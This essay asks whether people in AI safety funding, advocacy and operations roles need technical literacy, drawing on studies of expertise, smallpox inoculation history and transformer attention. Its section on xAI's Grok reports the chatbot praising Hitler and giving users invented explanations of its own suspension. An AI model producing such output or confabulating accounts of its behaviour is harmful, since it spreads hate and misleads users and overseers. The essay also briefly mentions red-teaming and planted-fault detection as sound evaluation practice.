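# Do You Need Technical Literacy to Contribute to AI Safety? Evidence from Funding, Advocacy and Organisational Work

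## The question and what "technical literacy" means

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through malicious use or malfunction. Much of it is research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has chapters on assessing risk and on developing secure and reliable systems, which cover topics such as evaluating systems, the risk of losing control of them, and verifying that a system works as its makers intended.

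Many people in AI safety have jobs other than research. Grantmakers find and judge projects for philanthropic funders. Advocates brief lawmakers, help draft bills or campaign in public. Generalists, the field's word for people in operations, recruiting, programme management and similar jobs, run the organisations where researchers work. Some people take support jobs at frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which train the most capable models. Before taking such a job, they have to decide whether their work there would make AI safer. People in the field disagree about whether these jobs require technical literacy, an understanding of how developers build, train and test AI systems.

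### Basic terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a *model* as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or text generation. Developers produce a modern model's behaviour by *training* rather than by writing out rules. In training, an algorithm uses examples to repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Fine-tuning* is training an already trained model on additional data to fit it to a task or make it more useful in general. *Inference* is running a trained model to generate an output from an input. *Compute* is the amount of calculation that training or inference takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), but the word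 can also mean the chips and data centres that do the calculating. An *evaluation* is a systematic assessment of a model's performance, capabilities, weaknesses or likely effects, before or after its release.

The relations between these things can matter for policy. *Techies Wanted*, a post that urges people with technical backgrounds to go into AI policy, tells of an influential policymaker who had not known that fine-tuning a model takes a small fraction of the compute used to train it. After learning this, the policymaker apparently came to favour restrictions on the open release of certain models. Anyone who can download a model can also fine-tune it, and fine-tuning can easily remove the developer's safeguards. The anecdote is second-hand and anonymous, but it gives some idea of how simple the relevant facts can be, since this one takes a minute to teach.

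### Three depths of literacy

Basic literacy is the ability to explain correctly, in plain words, how developers train and test a model and what they do not understand about it. For instance, a person with basic literacy knows that no programmer chose the patterns inside a model, and that good test results before release often overstate how useful a system will be in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this discrepancy the "evaluation gap".

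Conversational literacy is the ability to follow a paper and ask a researcher useful questions without being able to do the research. Research skill is the ability to produce technical work.

The distinction between conversational literacy and research skill comes from Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, who call the two interactional and contributory expertise. In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), they recall that their first published definition of interactional expertise, in 2002, required only "enough expertise to interact interestingly with participants" and to carry out a sociological analysis. In their more demanding 2015 account, a person gains interactional expertise through long immersion in specialists' talk, and can come to make technical judgements as sound as theirs without being able to do their work.

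Collins showed this skill in a 2000 argument with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project. Collins had spent years among the physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, and he pressed Barish on whether they knew enough to build their $100 million machines. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already brought the noise low enough, and that a 4-kilometre detector would get the rest of its sensitivity from its length. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of building up the light in the instrument that the large detector would need. It had not, so Collins asked whether some noise could depend on the configuration. "Of course," said Barish, but he thought dealing with such noise was a matter of hard work and saw no fundamental obstacle. Collins could not do a calculation in the field, but he could find the gap in a persuasive answer. This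 did not mean Barish was wrong, and LIGO detected gravitational waves in 2015.

Grantmakers and legislative staff spend much of their time in conversations of this kind. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, observes that peer reviewers have rarely practised the work they review, and that managers of large technical projects choose between technologies without doing the day-to-day technical work. Collins also watched committees at the US National Science Foundation reach technical decisions by talking, without running experiments.

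Collins then tested this fluency with an "imitation game", an adaptation of the Turing test. A gravitational-wave physicist emailed seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist in the field. Nine more specialists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins, and tried to identify his. Seven could not tell, and the other two picked Collins as the physicist. The test was easier for Collins because the rules excluded mathematical questions, nobody asked personal questions (such as who supervised his doctorate), and the organisers edited out obvious marks of style. The result shows that such fluency is possible, but it is little evidence of how many people could reach it, since the only candidate had spent nearly a decade deeply immersed in the field.

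*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a second, more informative round from 2015, with eight new questions and more kinds of people answering. Markers gave each answer one to four points, for a maximum of 32.

| Who answered | Average mark from four gravitational-wave physicists | Average mark from two social scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
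| Harry Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

The astronomers and astrophysicists barely beat the social scientists, even though they worked in the same department as the gravitational-wave physicists and one of them had sat through years of seminars on the subject. The numbers are tiny, but general scientific training seems to be a poor substitute for contact with the specialism itself. If AI is similar, a few years of conversation with safety researchers might prepare someone to judge their work better than a computer science degree would. The right-hand column shows that the social scientists who marked the answers gave everyone roughly the same score, which bears on a different worry, that non-experts cannot identify experts.

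Few grantmakers or campaigners could spend ten years this way, and Collins and Evans do not ask them to. They propose a thought experiment in which people who claim interactional expertise ask whether they could pass such a test in ideal conditions. The answer will usually be no, so they should then ask which questions they would fail and whether those failures undermine the claims they want to make. This standard also works for conversational literacy in AI safety. For example, someone comparing two proposals to test models for dangerous biological knowledge does not need a detailed understanding of chip design.

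The knowledge also goes out of date. In the 2015 round, Collins was sure the physicists were wrong about the reasons for building a detector underground and marked them down. Collins's own explanation had been correct a decade earlier, but the field had since moved on. AI changes faster. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains in capability came largely from bigger models and from more data and compute in initial training, but since January 2025 they have come increasingly from later stages of training and from extra compute at inference. Someone who learned the subject in 2023 and stopped reading would now be wrong about where progress comes from.

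### Field context and institutional knowledge

Two other kinds of knowledge are often mistaken for technical literacy in these debates. One is field context, which means knowing who works on what in AI safety, the main arguments and recent events. A recruiter can have a lot of it without knowing what a model weight is, while an excellent machine-learning engineer can enter the field with none.

Collins calls something close to this "domain-specific discrimination", the non-technical knowledge that experts use to judge their fellow experts. The standard example is a 1996 paper by the physicist Joseph Weber, which claimed a correlation between gamma-ray bursts and gravitational waves that Weber had reported years before. To an outsider, it looked like possible Nobel Prize work. Collins asked the physicists about it and found that nobody else had read it, because Weber's credibility had fallen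 so low. Even a careful reading of the paper would not have revealed that. By 2015 Collins was losing this sense of the community. Of 45 people who wrote emails in the first two days after a promising signal appeared, Collins roughly knew 20, and guessed that a few years earlier it would have been about 40. Collins thought that a few emails or phone calls could fill the gaps in technical knowledge, but that learning people's competence and biases takes years.

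*AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* gives a more hopeful estimate. Several participants suggested that, for most generalist roles, a competent senior professional can gain a working knowledge of the field in weeks. The two estimates probably concern different things. A newcomer can learn the names of the organisations and the outline of the main disputes in weeks. Collins took years to learn how much weight to give a particular researcher's enthusiasm for a particular project, and a grantmaker needs more of that knowledge than an office manager does.

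Institutional knowledge means knowing how a legislature, agency, company or foundation makes decisions, such as which committee will take up a bill or who must approve a grant. It isn't specific to AI, so a lobbyist may have twenty years of it before reading anything about language models.

*The case for taking your technical expertise to the field of AI policy* (2024), published by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites people working in Washington who say that even fairly modest technical credentials count there. But a degree may help its holder get a meeting for reasons unrelated to what the holder understands.

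### What "prerequisite" can mean

People who argue over whether technical literacy is a prerequisite are often answering different questions.

- How deep must the knowledge go? "You don't need to be able to code" is a reply to somebody who demands research skill. It leaves open whether the job calls for basic or conversational literacy.
- Does every person need it, or one person in the team? A foundation can keep a technical adviser, and a campaign can have a researcher check its leaflets. The arrangement works if the others can choose a good adviser and notice when to ask. An advocate alone in a room with a sceptical minister has nobody to turn to.
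- Does a person need it on the first day, or can it come on the job? Employers who hire only people who already have it will turn away some who could have learned it in a month. Basic literacy is quick to acquire. On Collins's evidence, full fluency is not.
- Is work without it useless, or only worse? In the strict sense a prerequisite is something without which the work fails. Most people who use the word seem to mean that the work suffers, which is a weaker claim and leaves room for a trade against other strengths. Some work can also do damage, as when a confident briefing leaves a legislator with a false belief about what a bill would cover.

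The answer can differ for each level of literacy. An organisation might reasonably want everyone to have basic literacy within a few months of joining and one or two people to have conversational literacy from the start, without requiring research skill from anyone outside the research team.

### The two positions

The case for requiring technical literacy is that each of these jobs eventually depends on judgements about the technology, such as whether an experiment would show what its proposer says, whether a clause in a bill would cover the systems it is aimed at, or whether a company's safety work is any good. Someone who cannot make these judgements has to rely on other people's, and has no good way of telling whose to trust. 80,000 Hours calls technical knowledge "crucial" in AI governance for understanding where the technology is heading and for designing policies. *Techies Wanted*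 adds that some influential AI policymakers have misunderstood what "open sourcing" means, and others the overall rate of AI progress.

Others argue that most of what such organisations lack has little to do with the technology. Judgement of people, knowledge of institutions and the ability to run things are scarce and take years to build, while the necessary facts about AI can be learned quickly or supplied by a colleague. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety needs more than engineers* points out that technical safety organisations also hire people, run events, raise money and explain their ideas to outsiders, and that "none of this requires linear algebra." Its writer, who went to graduate school for medieval history having assumed that the field had no use for a non-technical person, has also met people who gave up technical roles for communications, policy or operations because they thought the need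 there was greater.

Even this article tells readers to learn what is happening with AI and what the risks are, so hardly anyone in the dispute defends complete ignorance. People mostly disagree about how much more than basic literacy a given job requires, though in public campaigning they also disagree about whether basic literacy is necessary. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes Akshyae Singh, who trains online video makers to talk about AI risk and says that ordinary people, including parents, understand the danger once somebody explains it. In the same article, the commentator Anton Leicht doubts that non-experts have enough background knowledge to contribute productively, and admits he has no solution.

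## Louis XV's smallpox and the claim that money cannot buy expertise

One argument for technical literacy is that people without it cannot tell which experts to trust. The argument is not specific to AI, and John Wentworth's *What Money Cannot Buy* (2020) makes it clearly with examples about software, security and smallpox. Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, posted the essay on LessWrong, an online forum where many people in AI safety write.

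### The argument

Wentworth starts from a remark by the programmer and investor Paul Graham that people who are not good programmers can't tell who the good programmers are. A startup whose founders can't write software usually produces bad software, because none of them can pick out a good engineer from the many mediocre ones. Wentworth finds the same problem in interface design and computer security, and generalises it:

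1. In some fields, non-experts find it hard to judge performance.
2. Many people in those fields claim to be experts, and some of them sincerely believe it.
3. So a non-expert cannot buy good performance, however much money they spend.

Paying for lessons doesn't get around this, since people who sell bad work will also sell bad teaching.

The main example comes from 1774, when smallpox was spreading in Dorset. Dairy farmers knew that people who had caught cowpox, a mild disease of cattle, did not get smallpox. To protect his wife and two children, a farmer named Benjamin Jesty scratched their arms and rubbed in pus from an infected cow. All three had mild symptoms and recovered, and none ever caught smallpox, although it returned several times during their lives. Edward Jenner made the technique famous about twenty years later. Louis XV of France died of smallpox on 10 May 1774, despite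 having some of the most respected doctors in Europe. Wentworth argues that even a large reward would not have saved the king, because he had no way to tell Jesty from the many healers with worthless cures.

*When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, Wentworth's November 2020 sequel, applies this to rich people and governments. A chemist with tons of nitrogen and a few grams of hydrogen can make only a few grams of ammonia. Someone with plenty of money is likewise limited by what money can't buy, which Wentworth thinks is usually knowledge. Jeff Bezos could perhaps fund a cure for cancer within five years if he knew whom to pay. A reader replied that a billionaire can back many projects at once and build institutions to choose among them. The essay had already dismissed trying things more or less at random, because there are too many possibilities, but it doesn't address the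 point about institutions.

Wentworth offers partial remedies. Some basic reading is enough to rule out the worst supposed experts, though Wentworth admits to being unable to tell the best security experts from the middling ones. Judging which of several experts is right is often easier than working out the answer alone. People who stake something of their own on their advice, as Jesty did, deserve more trust. The essay's only full solution is to practise the skill and run tests first-hand.

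The argument depends mostly on its first premise, because the conclusion holds only to the extent that performance is hard to judge. Smallpox in 1774 is an awkward example of that difficulty.

### What the king could have bought

Europeans could already protect themselves against smallpox by inoculation, later called variolation, which meant deliberately infecting a healthy person with matter from a smallpox blister. The person usually had a mild case and was immune afterwards, but some died. According to the James Lind Library's *James Jurin*, Lady Mary Wortley Montagu brought the practice to Britain in 1721, after seeing it in Istanbul. Princess Caroline, who had power but no medical training, then had doctors try it on six condemned prisoners at Newgate. According to the James Lind Library, all six survived and were pardoned.

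In *A Letter to the Learned Dr. Caleb Cotes-Worth* (1722), James Jurin, a physician and the secretary of the Royal Society, compared deaths after inoculation with deaths from natural smallpox. He and a successor kept adding cases until 1728.

| Group | Deaths | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| People who caught smallpox in English and Welsh towns | 856 of 4,626 | 1 in 5 |
| People who caught smallpox in Boston, Massachusetts | nearly 900 of over 5,000 | about 1 in 6 |
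| All burials in London over 42 years | 65,079 of 903,798 | 1 in 14 |
| People inoculated in England by 1722 | 2 of 182 | 1 in 91 |
| People inoculated in Boston | 5 of about 300 | 1 in 60 |
| People inoculated in the full series to 1728 | 17 of 845 | 1 in 50 |

Comparing the first row with the last would overstate the benefit of inoculation, since a healthy person might never catch smallpox. Opponents said it was madness to run a certain risk to avoid an uncertain one. Jurin answered by calculating the lifetime chance of dying of smallpox. Of every 1,000 people born, 72 died of it. Another 386 died of other causes in their first year or two, and Jurin assumed that none of them had caught smallpox. That left 72 deaths among 614 people, or about 2 in 17. This figure does not depend on how many people escaped the disease, because if fewer caught it, a larger share of them must have died to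 produce the same number of deaths.

Among 1,000 people who had survived infancy, smallpox would eventually kill about 117. Inoculating all of them would kill about 11 at the early English rate, 17 at the Boston rate and 20 at the rate in the full series.

Jurin asked his informants for every case, with names, and counted disputed deaths against inoculation. According to the James Lind Library's *Zabdiel Boylston's evaluation of inoculation against smallpox*, he recorded only whether each patient lived or died, which avoided arguments over how severe a case was. His informants reported operations by licensed physicians, surgeons, apothecaries and lay women, so a reader could judge inoculation without first deciding whose credentials to respect.

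The numbers still needed interpretation. In *Mortality data, risk probability, and the psychology of assent in the enlightenment*, Spadafora (2021) recounts the apothecary Isaac Massey's objection that Jurin was comparing unlike groups. Inoculators turned away the poor and sickly, while the London death records included many people who had received little or no care. Massey put the risk of death for well-tended smallpox patients at only 1 in 42. If he was right, inoculation, with a risk of 1 in 50, was hardly safer, and a rich man with good doctors had little reason to try it. The Boston figures suggest that Massey overstated his case. Inoculators there took weak and strong patients aged from one to seventy and lost about 1 in 60, while natural smallpox was killing about 1 in 6 in the same town. Massey and Jurin could argue about this without knowing what smallpox was, but they had to understand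 what makes a comparison fair. A king who couldn't follow the argument would have needed an adviser to assess it for him.

In 1760, the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli converted the benefit into years of life in a memoir for the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris, which Bernoulli and Blower (2004), in *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox*, reprint in English. Bernoulli assumed that each year smallpox strikes one in *n* of the people who have not yet had it, and kills one in *m* of those it strikes. He then compared the number of people alive at age *x* in a world without smallpox with the number alive in the real one. The ratio between them is

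*m*·e^(*x*/*n*) / ((*m* − 1)·e^(*x*/*n*) + 1).

Bernoulli set both *n* and *m* at 8, which makes the ratio 1.12 at age 16. In his life table, 622 of 1,300 newborns were still alive at that age, so without smallpox there would have been 697. The average life would rise from 26 years 7 months to 29 years 9 months. If inoculation killed 1 in 200 newborns, the average would still be 29 years 7 months. Bernoulli considered 1 in 200 the worst case, but 1 in 50 had died in Jurin's series. At that rate, Bernoulli's method gives an average of about 29 years 2 months, still a gain of more than two and a half years.

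Bernoulli did not know why inoculation worked. He observed that nearly everyone recovered if the inoculator took proper care, and wrote, "This is a phenomenon which I have no intention of explaining."

One comment under Wentworth's essay defends the example by saying that Louis XV "didn't have data on hand from prior tests", but Jurin's first counts had been in print for half a century. The king also knew about inoculation. According to Google Arts & Culture, when his cousin asked permission to inoculate his own family in 1756, Louis, who was sceptical, replied, "You are master of your own children". Louis also seems to have thought himself immune because of an illness in his youth, in which case he was not looking for a cure among rival healers.

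His doctors and officials were no quicker to accept the evidence. The Parlement of Paris, the chief French law court, restricted inoculation in 1763, and the city's medical faculty only grudgingly tolerated it in 1768. ThatsMaths' *The End of Smallpox* (2012) notes that few people in France took it up, despite Bernoulli's analysis. Yet about six weeks after the king's death, doctors inoculated his successor, Louis XVI, and the new king's two brothers. The History News Network dates this to 18 June 1774 and Google Arts & Culture to 24 June. All three came through safely. Bernoulli's arithmetic probably had little to do with the decision. Louis XVI had just lost his grandfather to smallpox, and his wife, Marie-Antoinette, came from the court in Vienna, where inoculation was routine.

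Ordinary people in England had wanted inoculation decades earlier. *Fire with Fire*, a chapter in the history *War Against Smallpox* (2020), describes popular demand for it in the southern counties during the outbreaks of 1740–1. In 1756 a surgeon at Wotton-under-Edge claimed to have been inoculating people for sixteen years.

Wentworth is still right that no amount of money would have led the king to Jesty, whose method was safer than inoculation. But the evidence for it in 1774 was that three people in Dorset had not fallen ill, and even a good physician could not have concluded much from that. Someone had to try cowpox on more people and count the results, which a king could have paid them to do.

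### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Counting works well for smallpox because anyone can recognise a death, death follows within weeks, and a few hundred cases are enough to show a large difference. Most questions people bring to experts are harder to settle by counting. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice with no trustworthy opinions of their own in a field can choose between two experts who disagree, and he considers five kinds of evidence.

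The first is the experts' arguments. Novices usually can't check the technical premises, but they may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman treats this as a sign of greater knowledge, though an unreliable one, since a practised debater can give the same impression.

Novices can also ask how many other experts agree, but this helps only as far as those experts think for themselves. Suppose an expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. One endorsement then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by four, and a second from an independent expert of the same quality multiplies them by four again. If the second expert just repeats the first, the second endorsement doesn't change the odds. Goldman offers a proof that agreement adds nothing whenever the second expert is just as likely to adopt the first expert's belief if it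 is false as if it is true. Coady disputes this in *When experts disagree*, arguing that the proof depends on an illegitimate assumption.

Goldman regards credentials as another form of agreement, in which established experts vouch for newer ones. A novice can also consider whether experts' interests might bias them. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies had paid for. Part of this gap may arise because companies choose to fund studies of drugs they expect to do well. A bias that a whole field shares is harder for a novice to detect, because the other experts they might consult have it too.

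Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Only an astronomer can predict today that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to check. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something, even if a novice has no idea what. Experts who prove themselves this way can then vouch for others. Jurin's tables applied the same test to a treatment. Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed", because novices often can't get the relevant track record.

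### Levy's reply

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Neil Levy (2024) accepts that all five are real signs of reliability but doubts that novices can use them when it matters. Industry spokespeople often debate better than scientists. Novices cannot tell whether a consensus is suspiciously uniform unless they know how much researchers in that field should rely on each other, which differs even between neighbouring specialisms. Both sides of the climate dispute accuse each other of being swayed by money, and both can produce people with excellent credentials. Levy argues that a track record clear enough for outsiders to read would probably have ended the dispute already.

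Levy thinks people use these signs to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the major universities will trust a professor from one of them, and someone who trusts different institutions will use the same reasoning to choose a different expert. Louis XVI's decision fits this description quite well. Levy therefore recommends making signals of trustworthiness more accurate, rather than trying to teach novices to choose experts. When towns grew too large for buyers to know every seller, societies developed trade associations and rules on the quality of goods, and Levy wants something equivalent for knowledge.

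Levy's pessimism is convincing for long public disputes in which one side is trying to confuse people. It applies less well to a foundation choosing between two research teams, because the foundation can question both for hours and pay a third to check their results. Goldman sets aside the possibility that the novice learns the subject, assuming that time, cost or ability will prevent it. That is reasonable for a juror, but someone who spends years judging proposals in one field can reach conversational literacy. Levy also concedes in a footnote that judging between answers arguably takes less expertise than producing one.

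### Which signals exist in AI safety

Much of the debate among researchers about AI risk is public, so an outsider can easily find the arguments and see who leaves objections unanswered. But finding an objection that nobody has raised, as Collins did with Barish, takes conversational literacy.

Agreement among AI safety researchers is weaker evidence than it looks, because the field is small and many of them read the same work, have the same former colleagues and apply to the same few funders. Three people who reached a view independently may be better evidence than thirty who learned it from one another. Knowing the field helps in weighing agreement because it includes knowing who learned from whom.

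Credentials exist too, but mostly for related skills. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that someone can train a model, but much weaker evidence that they know how to control a system more capable than any that exists today.

It is easy to see that an expert has a conflict of interest, but hard to judge how much it should count against their claims. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that sell them. The cancer drug figures are a reason to be suspicious of a company's favourable report on its own model, but ignoring company researchers altogether would exclude some of the best-informed sources. Critics can also point out that safety nonprofits depend on donors who already believe the danger is serious.

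The biggest gap is in track records, because AI has not caused the kind of catastrophe that much of the field is trying to prevent, and so there is no record of which methods prevent it. If it never happens, the research may have worked, or the danger may have been small all along. Levy gives an everyday example of this problem. A driver can tell whether a mechanic has fixed the brakes, but not whether the brake pads needed replacing. Levy also remarks that a novice can easily see whether ChatGPT is working. It is harder to tell whether a model would behave safely in a situation that nobody has yet put it in.

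Some smaller outcomes can be counted. Anyone can check last year's forecasts of what models would be able to do by now. A team that claims to have a defence against misuse can invite outsiders to attack it and publish how many attacks succeed. Researchers can plant a fault in a model and see whether a proposed detection method finds it. The results may be as easy to read as Jurin's, but they raise Massey's question of whether the cases in the test resemble the ones that matter. Answering it takes some knowledge of how models behave under test and in use, and a funder who can't judge the answer has to rely on someone else's judgement.

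Wentworth's argument is therefore stronger when results are invisible or decades away than when they can be counted. It has little force against hiring an operations manager, because an employer will soon notice if staff aren't paid. It is stronger for choosing between research programmes meant to control future AI systems, but it also depends on someone like Jesty existing and another expert recognising him. AI safety researchers lack the same evidence as everyone else, and they disagree about which programmes are promising. More technical literacy would help a funder reject a proposal whose experiment can't show what the applicant says it will, but it would help much less in choosing between two sound proposals that rest on different guesses about what future systems will be like.

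## A test of transformer knowledge at a Washington policy conference

Two AI programmers once went around a conference in Washington, DC, asking people who said they worked in AI policy to explain how transformers work. The transformer is the neural network design behind today's language models. When they reached Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, he took them for beginners. He said a whiteboard would help, started on "queries, keys, and values", and kept going until they could interrupt to say who they were. They told him nobody else they had asked so far had been able to answer.

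Yudkowsky tells the story in *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?* (LLMs are large language models), part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that 2025 book, he and Nate Soares argue that machines smarter than humans would kill everyone and that countries should agree to stop the race to build them.

Yudkowsky was "a bit worried" by what the programmers told him, but he doesn't say when the conference took place, how many people they asked or what answer they would have accepted. He also passed the test himself. Even a few failures show that people could work in AI policy without being able to explain a transformer on the spot, but not how common this was or whether it made their work worse. To find out whether it did, someone would have to compare the bills and briefings of people who could answer with those of people who couldn't.

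### How attention works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Full Description of an LLM*, also in the supplement, explains the process using Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta has released. Llama has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and stores a list of 16,384 numbers, called a vector, for each one. Training adjusted these numbers, along with the rest of the model's 405 billion weights, to make the correct next token more probable.

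The stored vector for "right" is the same in "right-handed" and "right answer", so the model must get information from the surrounding words, which it does through attention. The model calculates shorter vectors, called queries, keys and values, from each token's vector. Roughly, a query represents the kind of information relevant to a token, a key represents what a token can be matched on, and a value is the information it supplies. The model compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, then mixes their values, giving more weight to the better matches.

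The supplement works through a tiny example with the query (−1, 1, −2) and two tokens to compare it with.

| Token | Key | Match | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2, −1) | 3 | 0.8 | (0, 3, 1, 2) |
| B | (−2, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.2 | (2, −2, 0, 1) |

Multiplying each number in the query by the corresponding number in A's key and adding the results gives A a match of −1 + 2 + 2 = 3. Raising 2 to the power of each match gives 8 for A and 2 for B, so A gets eight tenths of the weight and B gets two tenths. The weighted mix of the two values is (0.4, 2.0, 0.8, 1.8), which the model passes on to its later calculations.

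The paper that introduced the transformer, by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), *Attention Is All You Need*, writes the calculation for all tokens at once:

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

*Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values, and *d* is the number of entries in each key. Softmax turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, using powers of *e* (about 2.718) instead of 2. With this formula, the weights in the example would be about 0.76 and 0.24. The formula divides by √*d* because longer vectors tend to produce larger matches. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large matches would leave softmax with extremely small gradients, which training uses to adjust the model's parameters.

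Llama calculates 128 queries for each token in each of its 126 layers. After attention, each layer runs a separate calculation, called a feed-forward network, on every token's vector. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A short program written by humans picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

### What longer texts cost

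Yudkowsky and Soares single out the amount of computation attention requires as a detail that may matter for policy. Since the model compares each token with all the tokens before it, 1,000 tokens make about half a million pairs and 10,000 tokens make about 50 million. Ten times the text therefore needs about a hundred times the attention computation. They conclude that an AI system would need at least a hundred times the compute to work on a project ten times larger, unless its developers do "something clever".

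The hundredfold rule is wrong for texts of ordinary length. Llama needs about 810 trillion operations to process 1,000 tokens. Nearly all of these are in steps that handle one token at a time, so they grow only in proportion to the text. Using the supplement's figures for Llama's size, each pair of tokens adds roughly 8 million operations, or about 4 trillion for 1,000 tokens. For 10,000 tokens, the pairs add about 410 trillion operations and everything else takes 8,100 trillion, so ten times the text takes between ten and eleven times as many operations in total. Comparing pairs would take as many operations as the rest of the model only at about 200,000 tokens, the length of a long novel. The hundredfold rule becomes roughly right well beyond that length.

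One way to avoid the problem, which Vaswani and colleagues suggested in 2017, is to let each token attend only to a fixed number of its neighbours. The computation then grows in proportion to the length of the text, but information from distant tokens has to pass through more layers.

Policymakers might need to know this when forecasting how soon AI could take over very large jobs, such as maintaining a big company's software. Someone who had learned only the hundredfold rule would expect using AI for such jobs to stay expensive for longer than the arithmetic implies.

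### Facts that affect policy decisions

The supplement's other policy-relevant facts are simpler.

- **Training is separate from running.** A treaty could restrict the training of new models and still let people use existing ones. Training Llama took about 38 septillion operations (38 followed by 24 zeros), around 47 billion times as many as the finished model needs to process 1,000 tokens. A negotiator who believed that models learn from every conversation as they run might think the two impossible to regulate separately.
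- **That separation could end.** A future algorithm might keep learning while people use it, and a treaty written around today's methods could then fail to cover it. Negotiators therefore have to decide who can update the definitions, and how quickly.
- **Developers grow models instead of designing them line by line.** This affects what a law can reasonably demand. Engineers wrote the code that runs Llama, but they can't say what most of its weights do. A law that required them to explain every part would be impossible to obey, so legislators might require tests of the model's behaviour instead.
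- **A handful of people found the transformer.** This affects how much warning governments should expect before the next breakthrough, and whether they should restrict research as well as large training runs. The 2017 paper had eight authors, who trained their larger model in three and a half days on eight chips. Llama's training took more than a million times as much compute, so a law that applied only to training runs of Llama's size would not have covered the transformer.

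The size of the improvement matters too. Recurrent networks, the previous standard, process text one token after another, while a transformer can process all of a training text's tokens at once. On a standard test of English-to-German translation, the larger transformer scored 28.4, compared with 26.3 for a group of recurrent models that had used about eight times as much compute. But the eight authors built on the work of other researchers, who had already combined attention with recurrent networks. A single breakthrough is also weak evidence of how many people the next one will take.

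### The "MechaHitler" episode

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, spent hours praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares use this to show why it matters that models are grown rather than programmed. A company can push a model in one direction and get behaviour it neither wanted nor predicted, but people who think of a chatbot as ordinary software may assume that a programmer told it to behave that way. A deliberate instruction calls for action against the people who wrote it, while an accident calls for better testing.

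xAI blamed some written instructions. Besides training a model, a company can give it a system prompt, which is text that tells it how to respond to users. As Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, xAI had changed Grok's published prompt a few days earlier, telling it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". In August, xAI's head of legal affairs gave members of Congress a more specific explanation, in a letter obtained by Jewish Insider. An update on 7 July had accidentally reactivated old instructions, including directions to "tell it like it is" and to reflect the user's tone. The company said it had not changed the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning.

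xAI had an obvious interest in calling the episode a bug. If its account is true, people did write the instructions that set Grok off, but none of the lines the company quoted mentioned Hitler. Full Fact's *How to stop AI chatbots going rogue* (2025) explains why this kind of accident is hard to prevent: no engineer can consider every combination of inputs that a new instruction might meet.

The members of Congress had asked mostly sensible questions. Their July letter, published by Congressman Gottheimer's office as *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm Over Grok* (2025), asked whether xAI had altered the model's parameters, training data, fine-tuning or moderation. But the first question began by noting that Grok had "repeatedly attributed its change in behavior to 'Elon's recent tweaks.'" A chatbot can produce a convincing explanation of its own behaviour without any record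 of what its developers changed. When X suspended Grok that August, the chatbot gave users a detailed political explanation. Musk replied, according to Vice, that it "doesn't actually know why it was suspended".

Still, a chatbot can sometimes repeat instructions from its prompt. In February 2025, Grok told users that it had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Czopek, an xAI engineer then admitted that an employee had made the change. Anyone who had learned only that models are grown, and so ruled out deliberate instructions, would have been wrong. Basic literacy helps people list the possible causes and ask about each, but they need evidence from the company to find out which one was responsible.

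In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), released by Senator Hickenlooper's office, lawmakers condemned the company for failing to take "reasonable measures" against hate speech. Their criticism applies whether the problem came from training or from the prompt.

Technical knowledge also doesn't help with every question about a technology company. Yudkowsky and Soares joke that the chief executive of X resigned the next day "for some reason". Her departure had been months in the making, according to a news report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

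### One person in a group of dozens

Yudkowsky and Soares would feel more optimistic if at least one person in a group of dozens could sketch the query, key and value matrices, because an important fact might depend on such a detail. They don't think everyone in AI policy needs to be able to do this.

By that standard, the result in Washington may not have been so bad. If the programmers had asked thirty people, one correct answer would have been enough. But strangers at a conference may never consult each other, so the standard makes more sense for people who work together. A legislator's office with five staff would probably have to share an adviser with other offices. The supplement gives no reason for choosing "dozens" over ten or a hundred, so the number is best read as a rough guess.

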